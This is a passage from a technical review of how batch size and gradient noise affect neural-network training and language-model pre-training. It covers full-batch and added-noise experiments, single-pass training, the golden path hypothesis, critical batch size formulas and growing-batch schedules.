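| As above, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| As above, with a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| As above, with the penalty on groups of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Geiping and colleagues made training more stable by adding gradient clipping, which shortens a step whenever the gradient is too long. The full-batch network then reached about the same training loss as the SGD network but was still nearly two points less accurate. To close this gap, they divided the images into fixed groups and penalised the squared length of each group's gradient. Smith and colleagues had derived this penalty as the hidden bias of small-batch SGD.

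The training program still shifted and mirrored the images at random. Geiping and colleagues removed this last source of randomness by making ten altered copies of each image in advance. The full-batch network then reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images.

These results show that a network can generalise well without gradient noise. They do not show that noise is useless in ordinary training, because the successful method uses a penalty that imitates an effect of small batches. When Geiping and colleagues added the same penalty to SGD, accuracy rose only from 95.70% to 95.81%, less than the variation between runs. This suggests that SGD was already getting most of the penalty's benefit from its small batches. The method without gradient noise also needed ten times as many passes over the data, with extra computation for the penalty in each, and Geiping and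 colleagues do not recommend it for practical use.

### Adding noise to a large batch

Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, did the converse experiment, in which they kept the batch large and put the noise back. At each update they drew two separate batches, with gradients g₁ and g₂, and used

α × g₁ + (1 − α) × g₂

in place of the usual gradient. The two weights add up to one, so the average update stays the same. The variance of the noise is multiplied by α² + (1 − α)². With α = 10 this factor is 100 + 81 = 181, which gives a batch of 5,000 about as much noise as an ordinary batch of 28.

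They trained three networks ten times at each setting, with Adam, and stopped each run when the training loss reached a fixed low value. As they raised α at a batch size of 5,000, test accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, much as it did when they shrank an ordinary batch. The best results were at least as good as those with small batches:

| Dataset | Best without added noise | Best with added noise, batch size 5,000 |
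|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.17% (batch size 900) | 90.35% (α = 3) |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.05% (batch size 100) | 88.26% (α = 10) |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.40% (batch size 600) | 61.53% (α = 5) |

Mori and Ueda say that large batches with added noise outperform small batches, but the differences on the two CIFAR sets are no larger than the variation between runs. The safer conclusion is that added noise can make up for a large batch. But noisier runs needed more updates to reach the final training loss, so some of the improvement could come from the extra updates, as Hoffer and colleagues would predict. Mori and Ueda also kept Adam's default settings, so a better learning rate might have helped the large batches without added noise.

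The kind of noise seems to matter. Mori and Ueda's noise comes from differences between examples, so it is strongest in the directions where the examples' gradients differ most. Hoffer and colleagues preserved this pattern too when they multiplied each example's gradient by a random number, and they got results similar to those from a higher learning rate. Shallue and colleagues had no success with ordinary random noise. In Geiping and colleagues' 300-update runs, one simple form of noise raised full-batch accuracy from 75.42% to 79.25% and another lowered it to 61.41%.

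When training repeats data, the best evidence is that very large batches make some networks generalise worse, even with the same number of updates and a well-chosen learning rate. The effect is smaller than in early comparisons and starts at larger batch sizes. On CIFAR-10, Keskar and colleagues saw a clear gap with batches of 5,000 images, but Smith and colleagues' main network lost only 0.3 points between batch sizes of 2,048 and 8,192. Label smoothing or a gradient penalty can make up for at least part of the gradient noise lost with large batches.

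Almost all of this evidence comes from networks that saw the same images dozens or thousands of times. The LSTM also trained for many epochs, on a small collection of text. The main exception is Shallue and colleagues' work with larger text collections. One of these had 25.8 billion sentences, and training probably didn't get through all of them even once, but they measured only how quickly each batch size reached a target on it. They did compare final errors on the smaller set of news text, but the model was still improving when they stopped, and the lowest error came from the largest training budget.

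## What changes when every example is new

Gradient noise could still matter in single-pass training, but it can no longer help by limiting overfitting to a fixed training set.

### Why a single pass leaves no fixed sample to overfit

Suppose that the weights are at θ and the training program draws a new example z. Earlier updates did not use z, so θ does not depend on it. The average gradient over every example the source could have produced is therefore

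E[∇ℓ(θ; z)] = ∇L(θ)

which is the gradient of the expected loss. The same holds for a batch of new examples, whatever its size, and again for the next batch after the update.

In a single-pass run, the model has never seen the examples in a batch before it updates on them, so its loss on the batch before the update is an unbiased estimate of its loss on held-out data. The training curve is therefore also a noisy validation curve.

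Neither statement holds once an example is reused, because the weights already depend on it. For example, suppose a model learns a single number, w, to predict numbers drawn from a distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of one. Its loss on an example z is (w − z)²/2. Repeated training on the same ten examples moves w to their average, where the gradient of the training loss is zero. That average usually differs from the true mean, so the gradient of the expected loss is not zero there. Over many training sets of ten, the average loss is 0.45 on the training examples and 0.55 on new ones.

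*Large Scale Online Learning* (Bottou and Le Cun, 2003) gives an early statement of this difference between new and repeated examples. It also examines how much a model loses by seeing each example only once. It compares the weights that best fit t examples with the weights after a single pass over them, using a batch size of one and steps that shrink as 1/t. Near a minimum, and with steps scaled to suit the curvature, both sets of weights have an average squared distance of about K/t from the best possible weights, with the same constant K.

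In the number-predicting model, the two results are identical. If the t-th step has length 1/t, the update is

w_t = w_{t−1} − (w_{t−1} − z_t)/t

which keeps w equal to the average of the examples so far. One pass over ten examples therefore ends at the same value as endless repetition.

Bottou and Le Cun also tested their result on simulated data, using a single artificial neuron with 20 inputs. For the same number of examples, the single pass and the full-batch method had almost the same test error, but the single pass took less time. They concluded that, when data are plentiful, a program should process new examples instead of revisiting old ones. This is an argument about computing time, like Wilson and Martinez's, and their proof covers only the area around a single minimum. It gives no reason to think that gradient noise leads to better minima.

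### Training and validation loss in language models

If a language model does not overfit, its validation loss should fall along with its training loss. *Manacá-1B* (2026), a report on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes such a run. Training loss fell from 11.41 to 2.48, while validation loss fell to 2.07 and was still declining at the end. Validation loss was below training loss throughout, whereas overfitting would tend to push it above. Noise alone would not keep one curve consistently below the other, so the held-out text may have been easier to predict.

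*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compared a model's loss on the same batch before and after training on it, so differences between texts could not affect the comparison. It did this at several points in a pre-training run. The loss dropped sharply when the model trained on the batch and reached its lowest point about 25 updates later, possibly because momentum carries part of each gradient into later updates. It then rose slowly to the level of a model that had never seen the batch. The model fit each batch slightly better than new text, but most of that advantage was temporary.

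Liu, Xie and colleagues infer that language models do not need implicit regularisation to close a train–test gap, since the gap is already small. But regularisation can still help in other ways. When Vyas and colleagues trained an image classifier in a single pass, a small amount of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, lowered its test loss. Gradient noise might likewise lower a model's expected loss even when there is no overfitting to prevent.

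### Noise near a minimum

In the simplest case, noise only makes the loss worse. Take a single weight w with an expected loss of hw²/2, where h is the curvature. The gradient is hw, and a batch gradient adds noise with variance σ²/B. One update gives

w_new = (1 − ηh) × w − η × noise

The first term moves the weight towards the minimum at zero, and the second pushes it about at random. The two effects balance when the variance V of the weight stops changing, which requires

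V = (1 − ηh)² × V + η²σ²/B

Solving for V and multiplying by h/2 gives the average amount by which the loss stays above its minimum:

excess loss = ησ² / [2B(2 − ηh)]

With h = σ² = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the excess loss is 0.026 at a batch size of one and 0.00026 at a batch size of 100. When the learning rate is small, the excess loss is close to σ²/4 times the temperature, η/B.

If both runs start at w = 1, they have reached these levels after 100 updates. By then the large-batch run has used 10,000 examples and the small-batch run only 100. After 100 examples, the large-batch run has made one update and still has a loss of 0.405. The larger batch is therefore better at equal steps but much worse at equal examples. (With a learning rate of 1, that one update would bring the loss down to 0.005, but no single learning rate suits every direction in a real network.)

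The excess loss is also temporary. If the small-batch run switches to a batch size of 100 after its loss levels off, its excess loss falls from 0.026 to about 0.0003 within 30 updates. Lowering the learning rate to 0.001 would eventually have much the same effect.

Vyas and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of weights and any fixed learning-rate schedule, assuming a quadratic loss and random noise of constant strength. The weights at any step then equal the weights that noise-free training would have reached plus a weighted sum of all the past noise. This sum averages to zero, so the average weights are the same for every batch size. In the expected loss, the products of the noise-free weights and the noise also average to zero, so the expected loss is the noise-free loss plus a term proportional to the noise variance. A smaller batch can only increase that term.

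Real networks do not meet these assumptions, because their losses have many minima and their gradient noise varies with the weights. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) moved the weights of untrained language models by random amounts and found that larger moves made the gradients noisier. Determining whether noise is merely a nuisance in single-pass training therefore requires experiments.

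### The same networks with new and repeated data

Vyas and colleagues trained three networks, each in a single-pass and a repeated-data version.

| Network | Single-pass version | Repeated-data version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images like those in CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of those images |
| ConvNeXt-T (image classifier) | ImageNet for ten epochs, with randomly altered images | A tenth of ImageNet, or 128,000 images |
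| GPT-2-small (language model with 124 million parameters) | C4, a large collection of web text | A limited sample of C4 |

The batch sizes in the paper's appendices include 32, 512 and 1,024 images for CIFAR-5m, 2,048 images for ImageNet, and 64 and 512 sequences for C4. The ImageNet experiment only approximates single-pass training, because the network saw a version of each photograph ten times.

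With repeated data, large-batch runs improved faster at first but then levelled off, and small-batch runs overtook them. This agrees with Keskar and colleagues' findings and with Smith and colleagues' equal-update test. In single-pass training, the small-batch runs never caught up, and larger batches gave a lower test loss at any given number of updates for all three networks. Each result is an average of at least four runs.

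The larger batches had the benefit of more data, since a run with 512 images per batch uses 16 times as many images as a run with 32 in the same number of updates. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of images instead, larger batches did worse, with both new and repeated data. Small batches can therefore be more token-efficient, as the stale-gradient argument predicts. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, too, the language model trained with a large batch throughout took 75% fewer updates than the small-batch model but finished with a higher loss.

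Comparing runs after the same number of steps is still the right test of whether noise has a benefit of its own. If noise led the weights to a better region, a small-batch run should eventually overtake a large-batch one, as it did with repeated data. The loss curves alone cannot rule out a smaller benefit, since the extra data in the large-batch runs could have outweighed it. Vyas and colleagues therefore also changed the batch size partway through training.

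### Switching batch size during a run

There are two possible explanations for the higher loss of small-batch runs in single-pass training. Noise might send them to a different and worse region, or they might follow roughly the same path as large-batch runs, but less accurately and more slowly. Vyas and colleagues call the first possibility a "fork in the road" and the second the "golden path" hypothesis. After a switch to large batches, a small-batch run should remain worse if the first is right and quickly recover if the second is right.

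Vyas and colleagues trained one network with small batches and another with large batches, then raised the first network's batch size to match the second's. The first network's loss soon fell sharply. From then on, its loss curve was nearly identical to that of the network trained with large batches throughout, though it usually lagged by some number of updates. The small-batch phase had delayed training but had not led to a worse solution. They saw this with all three datasets and, for GPT-2-small, when they switched from 64 to 512 sequences per batch at several different points.

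They also switched from large batches to small ones. The loss rose immediately, because the noisier updates could not keep it as low, and then followed the curve of a run with small batches throughout, again with a shift in some cases. In the one-weight example, too, the batch size determines how far the weight strays from the minimum but not where the minimum is.

### Comparing predictions

Two models with the same loss can make different predictions. To check whether the switched networks had learned the same thing as the large-batch ones, Vyas and colleagues measured the total variation distance between their predictions. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two networks assigned to each possible answer. If one classifier gives an image a 70% chance of being a cat, 20% a dog and 10% a bird, and another gives 50%, 40% and 10%, the distance is (0.2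 + 0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-5m with 32 images per batch for 1,500 updates and then with 512. At the switch, it had seen 48,000 images, while a network that used 512 from the start had seen 768,000 after the same number of updates. Shortly after the switch, the two networks were about as far apart, when compared at equal loss, as two large-batch networks that started from different random weights. A network that kept the smaller batch size remained further from the large-batch network.

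This baseline is fairly lenient, because two networks with different starting weights can disagree about many individual images. Vyas and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-5m test with every network starting from the same weights, and the result held for batch-size switches from 32 images to 512 and to 1,024. GPT-2-small gave similar results after switches from 64 to 512 sequences. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth had a similar effect to raising the batch size, as expected if both simply reduce noise.

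These results are good evidence against a lasting effect of noise on what these networks predict, but they do not cover networks that make the same predictions with different weights. The ReLU example of Dinh and colleagues showed that such networks can have very different sharpness, and they can therefore respond differently to fine-tuning. Vyas and colleagues found no simple version of the golden path in the weights themselves, because networks can compute the same function with their internal units in different orders.

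The language model was also small, and its standard run lasted only 4,800 updates. Noise might have effects that appear only in larger models or much longer runs.

### Larger language models with equal tokens

Fazla and colleagues compared batch sizes in models of up to a billion parameters, training on about 20 tokens per parameter without repeating any data. Unlike Vyas and colleagues, they gave every batch size the same number of tokens. They also tested a batch size that started small and grew as the weights moved away from their starting values. The table gives the validation loss averaged over three runs. Fixed batch sizes are counted in sequences of 2,048 tokens.

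| Parameters | Tokens | Small batch | Large batch | Growing batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 3.461 (32 sequences) | 3.514 (512 sequences) | 3.435 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 2.919 (32 sequences) | 2.871 (512 sequences) | 2.848 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.685 (64 sequences) | 2.670 (2,048 sequences) | 2.633 |

For the smallest model, small batches used tokens more efficiently than large ones. For the other two, large batches were more efficient despite far fewer updates (4,769 rather than 152,588 in the billion-parameter model). Fazla and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for the small batches and scaled it by the square root of the batch size for the larger ones, which should have favoured small batches. But they kept Adam's averaging settings fixed, which may have favoured larger batches.

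The growing batch did best at every size, with 5% to 9% as many updates as the small batch. This fits the golden path hypothesis, since small batches make quick early progress and larger ones then remove the noise. It would also fit if noise helps at the start of training, as Smith and colleagues found with repeated data. This comparison can't distinguish the two explanations, and the best evidence for the golden path hypothesis is still the similarity in predictions that Vyas and colleagues found.

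Small batches showed no advantage in validation loss, and they showed none on downstream tasks either. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a short passage, the 600-million-parameter model scored 40.4% when trained with small batches and 43.1% with large ones. The billion-parameter model scored 50.9% with small batches and 51.1% with large ones.

Fazla and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on images for many epochs, and the older pattern returned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, the network trained with 64 images per batch had a higher training loss than the one trained with 512 (0.00026 compared with 0.00020) but a lower test loss. On ImageNet, the larger batch gave the lower test loss, 0.914 compared with 0.926, and the test losses largely followed the training losses.

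The ImageNet network went through its data 90 times, so repetition alone doesn't make small batches generalise better. Fazla and colleagues point out that the networks fitted the CIFAR training sets almost perfectly, while the train–test gap on ImageNet stayed small. The benefit of noise may depend on whether a network has begun to fit the peculiarities of its training set. Repeating the data makes that possible, but it can take many epochs on a large dataset.

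### Where noise could still have a lasting effect

New data remove the mismatch between the training loss and the expected loss, but the expected loss of a neural network can have more than one minimum. For example, it could have a narrow valley with a lowest loss of 3 next to a broad valley with a lowest loss of 2. A run without noise that starts in the narrow valley can stay there however much new data it processes, while a noisier run might escape.

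Vyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and cite a simple example published by Wu and co-authors in 2018. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) gives another with a single weight, where gradient descent ends in either a local minimum or the global minimum, depending on the learning rate. The paper's theory also describes how gradient noise provides further ways to escape local and sharp minima. The golden path hypothesis is therefore a claim about the networks and data people use in practice, and no general theorem could prove it.

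Noise might also affect which of several solutions with the same expected loss training reaches. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, start from the modified loss that Smith and colleagues derived, which includes a penalty on the squared length of the batch gradients. This penalty does not vanish at a minimum of the expected loss, because no model can predict every label exactly. The penalty can therefore favour some equally good solutions over others, even with unlimited data.

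Xu and colleagues solved this problem for deep linear networks, which multiply their inputs by several matrices in a row, trained with a squared-error loss. They found that SGD tends towards the solution with the least gradient noise, which is not always the flattest. If the labels are equally noisy in every output, the two are the same. If some outputs are much noisier than others, SGD can move towards sharper solutions, with no upper limit on the sharpness. This drift stopped when they switched a linear network to full-batch training. In small non-linear networks, including transformers (the type of network behind most language models), more uneven label noise also led to sharper solutions.

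Xu and colleagues suggest that language is an uneven case, because a word such as "the" is often easy to predict while nouns and verbs are much harder. If so, SGD should move language models towards sharper solutions, but Liu, Xie and colleagues proved a drift towards flatter ones. In their setting, which uses the standard language-model loss, the variance of the gradients equals the curvature at the minimum loss, so reducing one also reduces the other. With the squared-error loss that Xu and colleagues use, the two are equal only in special cases. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, but Xu and colleagues also saw sharpening in experiments with a cross-entropy loss, the kind that language models use.

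Neither theory predicts a lower expected loss, so neither conflicts with the single-pass experiments. The two theories differ on how small batches affect curvature, which could matter for fine-tuning. The effect on curvature may be small. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports one experiment in which sharpness settled at about 200 with a batch size of 100 and about 208 with the full batch, a difference of 4%.

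In language models, the learning rate seems to strongly influence curvature. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) measures curvature by finding the shortest step along the current update direction that would make the loss rise. A shorter step means higher curvature. In saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, curvature fell quickly at the start of pre-training, then rose throughout the rest of the 4 trillion tokens as the learning rate came down. It kept rising during another 50 billion tokens of training on selected data.

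Flatness that a model gains from strong noise early in training may therefore not last until the end. Watts and colleagues found that shortening the final learning-rate decay reduced forgetting after fine-tuning, which fits this pattern. But Kalra and colleagues did not vary the batch size of their language models, so they could not separate its effect from that of the learning rate.

Even if small batches did produce flatter language models, the link between flatness and performance on new data might not carry over. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), networks trained on a fixed number of MNIST images followed the pattern that Keskar and colleagues reported. But the link between flatness and accuracy reversed across training sets of different sizes, where more data led to narrower valleys and higher accuracy.

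## Why pre-training uses large batches: time, hardware and the critical batch size

If small batches give a language model no lasting advantage, developers can choose the batch size based on time and cost. They use large batches mainly because a run with fewer updates can finish sooner. A model does not generally learn more from each token when the batch is large, and beyond a certain batch size it learns less.

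Updates have to happen one after another because each starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Within a batch, all gradients are computed from the same weights, so different processors can compute the gradients of different sequences at the same time and then average them. This is called data parallelism, and a larger batch allows it to use more processors.

Suppose one processor handles an illustrative 1,000 tokens per second and the training text has a trillion tokens. One processor would need about 32 years. If each batch contains 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, 64 processors can take one sequence each and finish in about 181 days. With 1,024 sequences per batch, 1,024 processors can finish in about 11 days. The processors must also exchange gradients at every update, and the run with 64 sequences per batch needs 16 times as many updates. Developers can use more processors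 on a small batch by dividing each layer's weights among them, but those processors must then also exchange intermediate results during each update.

All these runs process the same number of tokens, so they need about the same amount of computation. The important differences are the loss each run reaches and, if the large-batch run's loss is higher, the number of extra tokens it needs to match the others.

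### Trading tokens for time

McCandlish and colleagues derived a formula for this trade-off by asking how much one update can lower the loss. Take a single weight with average gradient G and curvature h, and let σ² be the variance of single-example gradients. An update with learning rate η lowers the loss by an expected

ηG² − ½η²h × (G² + σ²/B)

The first term is the progress from moving downhill. The second is the loss from overshooting, which grows with the length of the step and with the noise in it. The best learning rate balances the two:

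η_best = (1/h) / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = σ²/G²

With that learning rate, the expected improvement is

(G²/2h) / (1 + B_noise/B)

When B is much smaller than B_noise, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update. When B equals B_noise, an update makes half as much progress as it would without noise, so increasing the batch further can at most double the progress.

If each update makes 1 + B_noise/B times less progress than a noiseless one, a run needs that many times more updates to reach the same loss. Averaged over a whole run, this gives

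steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

where S_min is the number of steps that a run with an enormous batch would need, and B_crit is the critical batch size. The number of tokens is the number of steps times B:

tokens = S_min × (B + B_crit) = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

McCandlish and colleagues train models at many batch sizes and fit this curve to the results. They define the critical batch size, B_crit, as E_min/S_min, where E_min is the number of tokens that a run with a very small batch would need.

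The table shows an example with a critical batch size of 4 million tokens and a minimum of 100,000 steps, so the minimum number of tokens is 400 billion.

| Batch size | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 5 × S_min = 500,000 | 1.25 × E_min = 500 billion |
| 4 million tokens | 2 × S_min = 200,000 | 2 × E_min = 800 billion |
| 16 million tokens | 1.25 × S_min = 125,000 | 5 × E_min = 2 trillion |

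Raising the batch size from 1 million to 4 million tokens cuts the number of steps by 60% and raises the total tokens used by 60%. Raising it again to 16 million cuts the steps by only another 37.5% but multiplies the total tokens by 2.5. The trade-off worsens gradually, with no sudden threshold at the critical batch size, and a run at that size already needs twice the minimum number of tokens.

The derivation covers only one training step ahead and assumes the best learning rate for every batch size. It also concerns the loss being minimised, and McCandlish and colleagues say explicitly that it does not address generalisation. That omission matters less in single-pass training, because training then reduces the expected loss itself. They add that if noise were useful in itself, the critical batch size would be smaller than the formula implies.

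### The gradient noise scale

Training a model many times to find its critical batch size is expensive, so McCandlish and colleagues wanted to predict it from a single run. Their predictor is B_noise, the gradient noise scale. For a network with many weights, the simple version is

B_simple = (sum of the gradient variances of all the weights) / |G|²

where |G|² is the squared length of the average gradient. The full version also gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves more steeply. If a single weight has an average gradient of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, the noise scale is 100 examples. If the average gradient falls to 0.1 and the variance stays the same, the noise scale rises to 10,000. This is why larger batches become useful later in training, when the gradients are small. In the experiments, the critical batch size typically grew at least tenfold during a run.

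Smith and Le's noise scale, g ≈ ηN/B, is a different quantity from the gradient noise scale, despite the similar name. It measures how strongly noise perturbs the weights under the chosen training settings, so it changes with the batch size. The gradient noise scale describes the model and its data at one point in training. Its formula contains neither the batch size nor the number of training examples, and its value is itself a batch size. Smith and Le's theory predicts that the best batch size depends on the size of the dataset, but McCandlish and colleagues did not observe this dependence. The two quantities are still connected through the learning rate, because setting it too low inflates the gradient noise scale.

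Critical batch sizes ranged from 20 to over 10 million across image, text and game-playing tasks, and the simple noise scale predicted them to within about a factor of ten. For small language models, the noise scale depended on the loss and hardly at all on the number of weights. Larger models ended with higher noise scales only because they reached a lower loss.

The noise scale has predicted the critical batch size less well for modern language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill and co-authors measured both quantities directly for OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. They note that the theory assumes plain SGD, whereas language-model developers use Adam, and that its simple version also assumes equal curvature in every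 direction. The trade-off between steps and tokens can still exist when the noise scale fails to predict the critical batch size.

### More data raises the limit, but larger models barely do

Zhang and colleagues trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text, tuned Adam's settings separately for different batch sizes, and counted the updates each model needed to reach a target loss. The target was the loss that training with batches of 256 sequences reached after about 20 tokens per parameter.

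Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more tokens than the most efficient one. McCandlish and colleagues allow 100% more than the minimum, so their definition gives much larger values for the same runs. The last column of the table applies McCandlish and colleagues' definition to Zhang and colleagues' fitted curves, with sequences converted to tokens.

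| Parameters | Training tokens | Critical batch size, 20% overhead | Critical batch size, E_min/S_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.38 million tokens | 1.1 million tokens |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 0.71 million tokens | 2.8 million tokens |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 0.97 million tokens | 4.0 million tokens |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 1.3 million tokens | 5.7 million tokens |

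In this table, model size and data grow together. To separate their effects, Zhang and colleagues first held the data at about 3 billion tokens. The critical batch size then grew only as the parameter count to the power of 0.087, so a model 14 times larger could use a batch only about 26% larger. When they trained the 302-million-parameter model on different amounts of text, the exponent was 0.47, so ten times more text roughly tripled the critical batch size. Changing the sequence length from 512 to 4,096 tokens had little effect on the critical batch size when they held the tokens per batch constant, which supports measuring batch size in tokens.

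Zhang and colleagues fitted the critical batch size as 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the amount of training text. They count the batch in sequences of 512 tokens and describe D as being in billions of tokens, but their forecasts match the formula only if D is in millions. For 100 billion tokens they forecast 4,973 sequences, which is 2.5 million tokens. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) quotes the same formula with the batch in tokens. If D is also in tokens, the formula gives a batch of 3.4 million tokens for the same amount of text.

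| Training tokens | Forecast in the original units | Formula read in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.3 million tokens | 0.4 million tokens |
| 100 billion | 2.5 million tokens | 3.4 million tokens |
| 10 trillion | 22 million tokens | 29 million tokens |

The two readings happen to differ by only about a third, which matters less than how far the estimates extend beyond the data. The longest runs used about 25 billion tokens, so the second row extrapolates by a factor of 4 and the last row by a factor of 400.

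Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the growth. They analysed single-pass linear regression, taking the average of the weights over the run as the final result. In this setting the error depends on the learning rate and batch size only through the temperature, which is the learning rate divided by the batch size. Raising the temperature speeds up learning but increases the error from noise. When noise matters enough, the best temperature falls as the amount of data grows. The learning rate has a maximum, so the fastest way to reach the best temperature is to keep the learning rate near that maximum and enlarge the batch.

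This resembles Smith and Le's prediction that batches should grow with the dataset, but it doesn't involve overfitting or flat minima. In the same analysis, a batch size of one with a suitably low learning rate reaches the same error, up to a constant factor, but needs far more updates.

### The best batch size is a separate question

McCandlish and colleagues' formula implies that the smallest batch always needs the fewest tokens. Fabian Schaipp points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that this conflicts with experiments using AdamW (Adam with weight decay). In those experiments, the optimal batch size, meaning the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens, is well above one sequence and grows with the number of tokens. The critical batch size is the larger size at which training starts to need many more tokens to reach the same loss.

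Schaipp proposes a formula in which the loss has one term that shrinks as the batch grows and another that shrinks as the number of steps grows:

loss = E + A/N^α + B₀/M^β + C/K^γ

N is the number of parameters, M the batch size in tokens and K the number of steps, and the other letters are constants fitted to training runs. For a fixed number of tokens D = M × K, changing the batch size lowers one of the last two terms and raises the other, as in Shulgin and colleagues' bound. The loss is lowest at a batch size proportional to D^(γ/(β+γ)), regardless of model size. Fitted to 246 combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps, the formula gives an exponent of 0.566.

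Li and co-authors had earlier fitted the best batch size directly to the same runs, so the close agreement between their result and Schaipp's is not independent confirmation. Schaipp also compares both results with formulas from Bergsma and colleagues and from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The table shows the best batch size that each of the four gives for two amounts of text, assuming 2,048-token sequences for Bergsma and colleagues' formula.

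| Formula | Best batch size for 100 billion tokens | Best batch size for 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Schaipp | 1.1 million tokens | 15 million tokens |
| Li and co-authors | 1.1 million tokens | 15 million tokens |
| Bergsma and colleagues | 1.0 million tokens | 6.0 million tokens |
| DeepSeek | 3.2 million tokens | 76 million tokens |

The formulas agree to within about a factor of three at 100 billion tokens but differ more than tenfold at 10 trillion. All imply larger batches for longer runs, but none reliably predicts the exact size for a very long run.

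Training with a batch below the best size may also raise the loss only slightly. Bergsma and colleagues found little difference in loss among small batch sizes once they tuned the weight decay, and suggest that McCandlish and colleagues' formula may fit such runs after all. How well very small batches perform therefore depends partly on the optimiser's settings.

### Branching runs and growing batches

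Zhang and colleagues' method gives one critical batch size for a whole run, although the useful batch size changes during training. Merrill and colleagues measured it at several points in training. From each checkpoint of the two OLMo models, they continued training several times with different batch sizes, scaling the learning rate by the square root of the batch size, and compared the losses after 2 billion more tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss was within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller size.

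By this measure, the critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. The pattern was similar for both models. Merrill and colleagues chose the tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily and assumed that runs that matched after 2 billion tokens would continue to match.

A fixed batch of 16.8 million tokens would thus be too large early in the run, while a fixed batch of 4.2 million would waste time later. Merrill and colleagues therefore trained a billion-parameter model with a batch that started at 4.2 million tokens and doubled after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. They multiplied the learning rate by √2 at each doubling. They trained the model for 608 billion tokens, then for another 50 billion while reducing the learning rate to zero. They compared this run with two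 others that kept the batch fixed, one at 4.2 million tokens and one at 16.8 million.

| Batch size | Updates saved | Loss after 608 billion tokens | Final loss | Final error on downstream tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million tokens | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 1.000 |
| 4.2 million, rising to 16.8 million | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 1.008 |
| 16.8 million tokens | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 1.019 |

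Increasing the batch size during training gave the lowest loss, and the large batch's final loss was only 0.002 higher than the small batch's.

The last column shows how poorly each model predicts the correct answers to a collection of question sets, in bits per byte of text. The small batch did best on this measure, both at the end and before the learning rate fell to zero. This is one of the few results that could indicate a benefit of small batches that the loss does not capture. However, Merrill and colleagues report only one run of each kind, the final differences are below 2%, and the growing batch had lower loss than the small one in three of four measurements on other text.

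Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, make a similar recommendation for a different reason. Many developers now keep the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. Zhou, Huang and colleagues found that McCandlish and colleagues' trade-off does not hold during the constant phase. At first, a smaller batch reaches a given loss with fewer tokens, but later a larger batch does.

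The formula for the improvement from one update shows why. If the learning rate is small and fixed, the update lowers the loss only when

B > ½ηh × B_noise

The noise scale rises during training, and so does the minimum batch size needed to make progress. A run with a small batch eventually stalls at the noise floor described for the one-weight model in single-pass training. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, and found that this minimum and the most token-efficient batch size both rose as the loss fell.

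All these runs used the same learning rate, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. The inequality shows that lowering the learning rate would help a stalled small-batch run, just as enlarging the batch would. The crossing curves are therefore stronger evidence against keeping both the learning rate and the batch size fixed than against using small batches.

They also tested a growing batch on two models with the Qwen3 design. The batch rose from 2 million to 4, 5 and then 6 million tokens, changing every 125 billion tokens, while a comparison run kept it at 4 million. The growing batch gave a lower training loss and better scores on two tests of general knowledge. Over 500 billion tokens, this schedule takes about 140,000 updates, compared with 125,000 at a fixed 4 million, so here it improved performance but did not shorten the run. The gain nearly disappeared when they reduced the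 weight decay from 0.1 to 0.01. Merrill and colleagues had raised the learning rate with each batch increase, but doing so here brought no further improvement.

### Muon and other newer optimisers

The limit on batch size also depends on the optimiser, as Shallue and colleagues showed with momentum. Muon is the leading alternative to Adam for language models. Adam rescales each weight's step separately. Muon instead treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the whole update to have about the same strength in every direction, so that a few strong directions don't dominate.

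*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) compares batch sizes using a version of Muon that keeps the norm of each weight matrix fixed. The researchers trained a 208-million-parameter model on 10.4 billion tokens and searched for the best learning rate at each batch size. The lowest loss varied by at most 0.001 across batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, and by at most 0.004 when the range was extended to 2 million. Going from the smallest batch to the largest cuts the number of updates from about 40,000 to 5,000.

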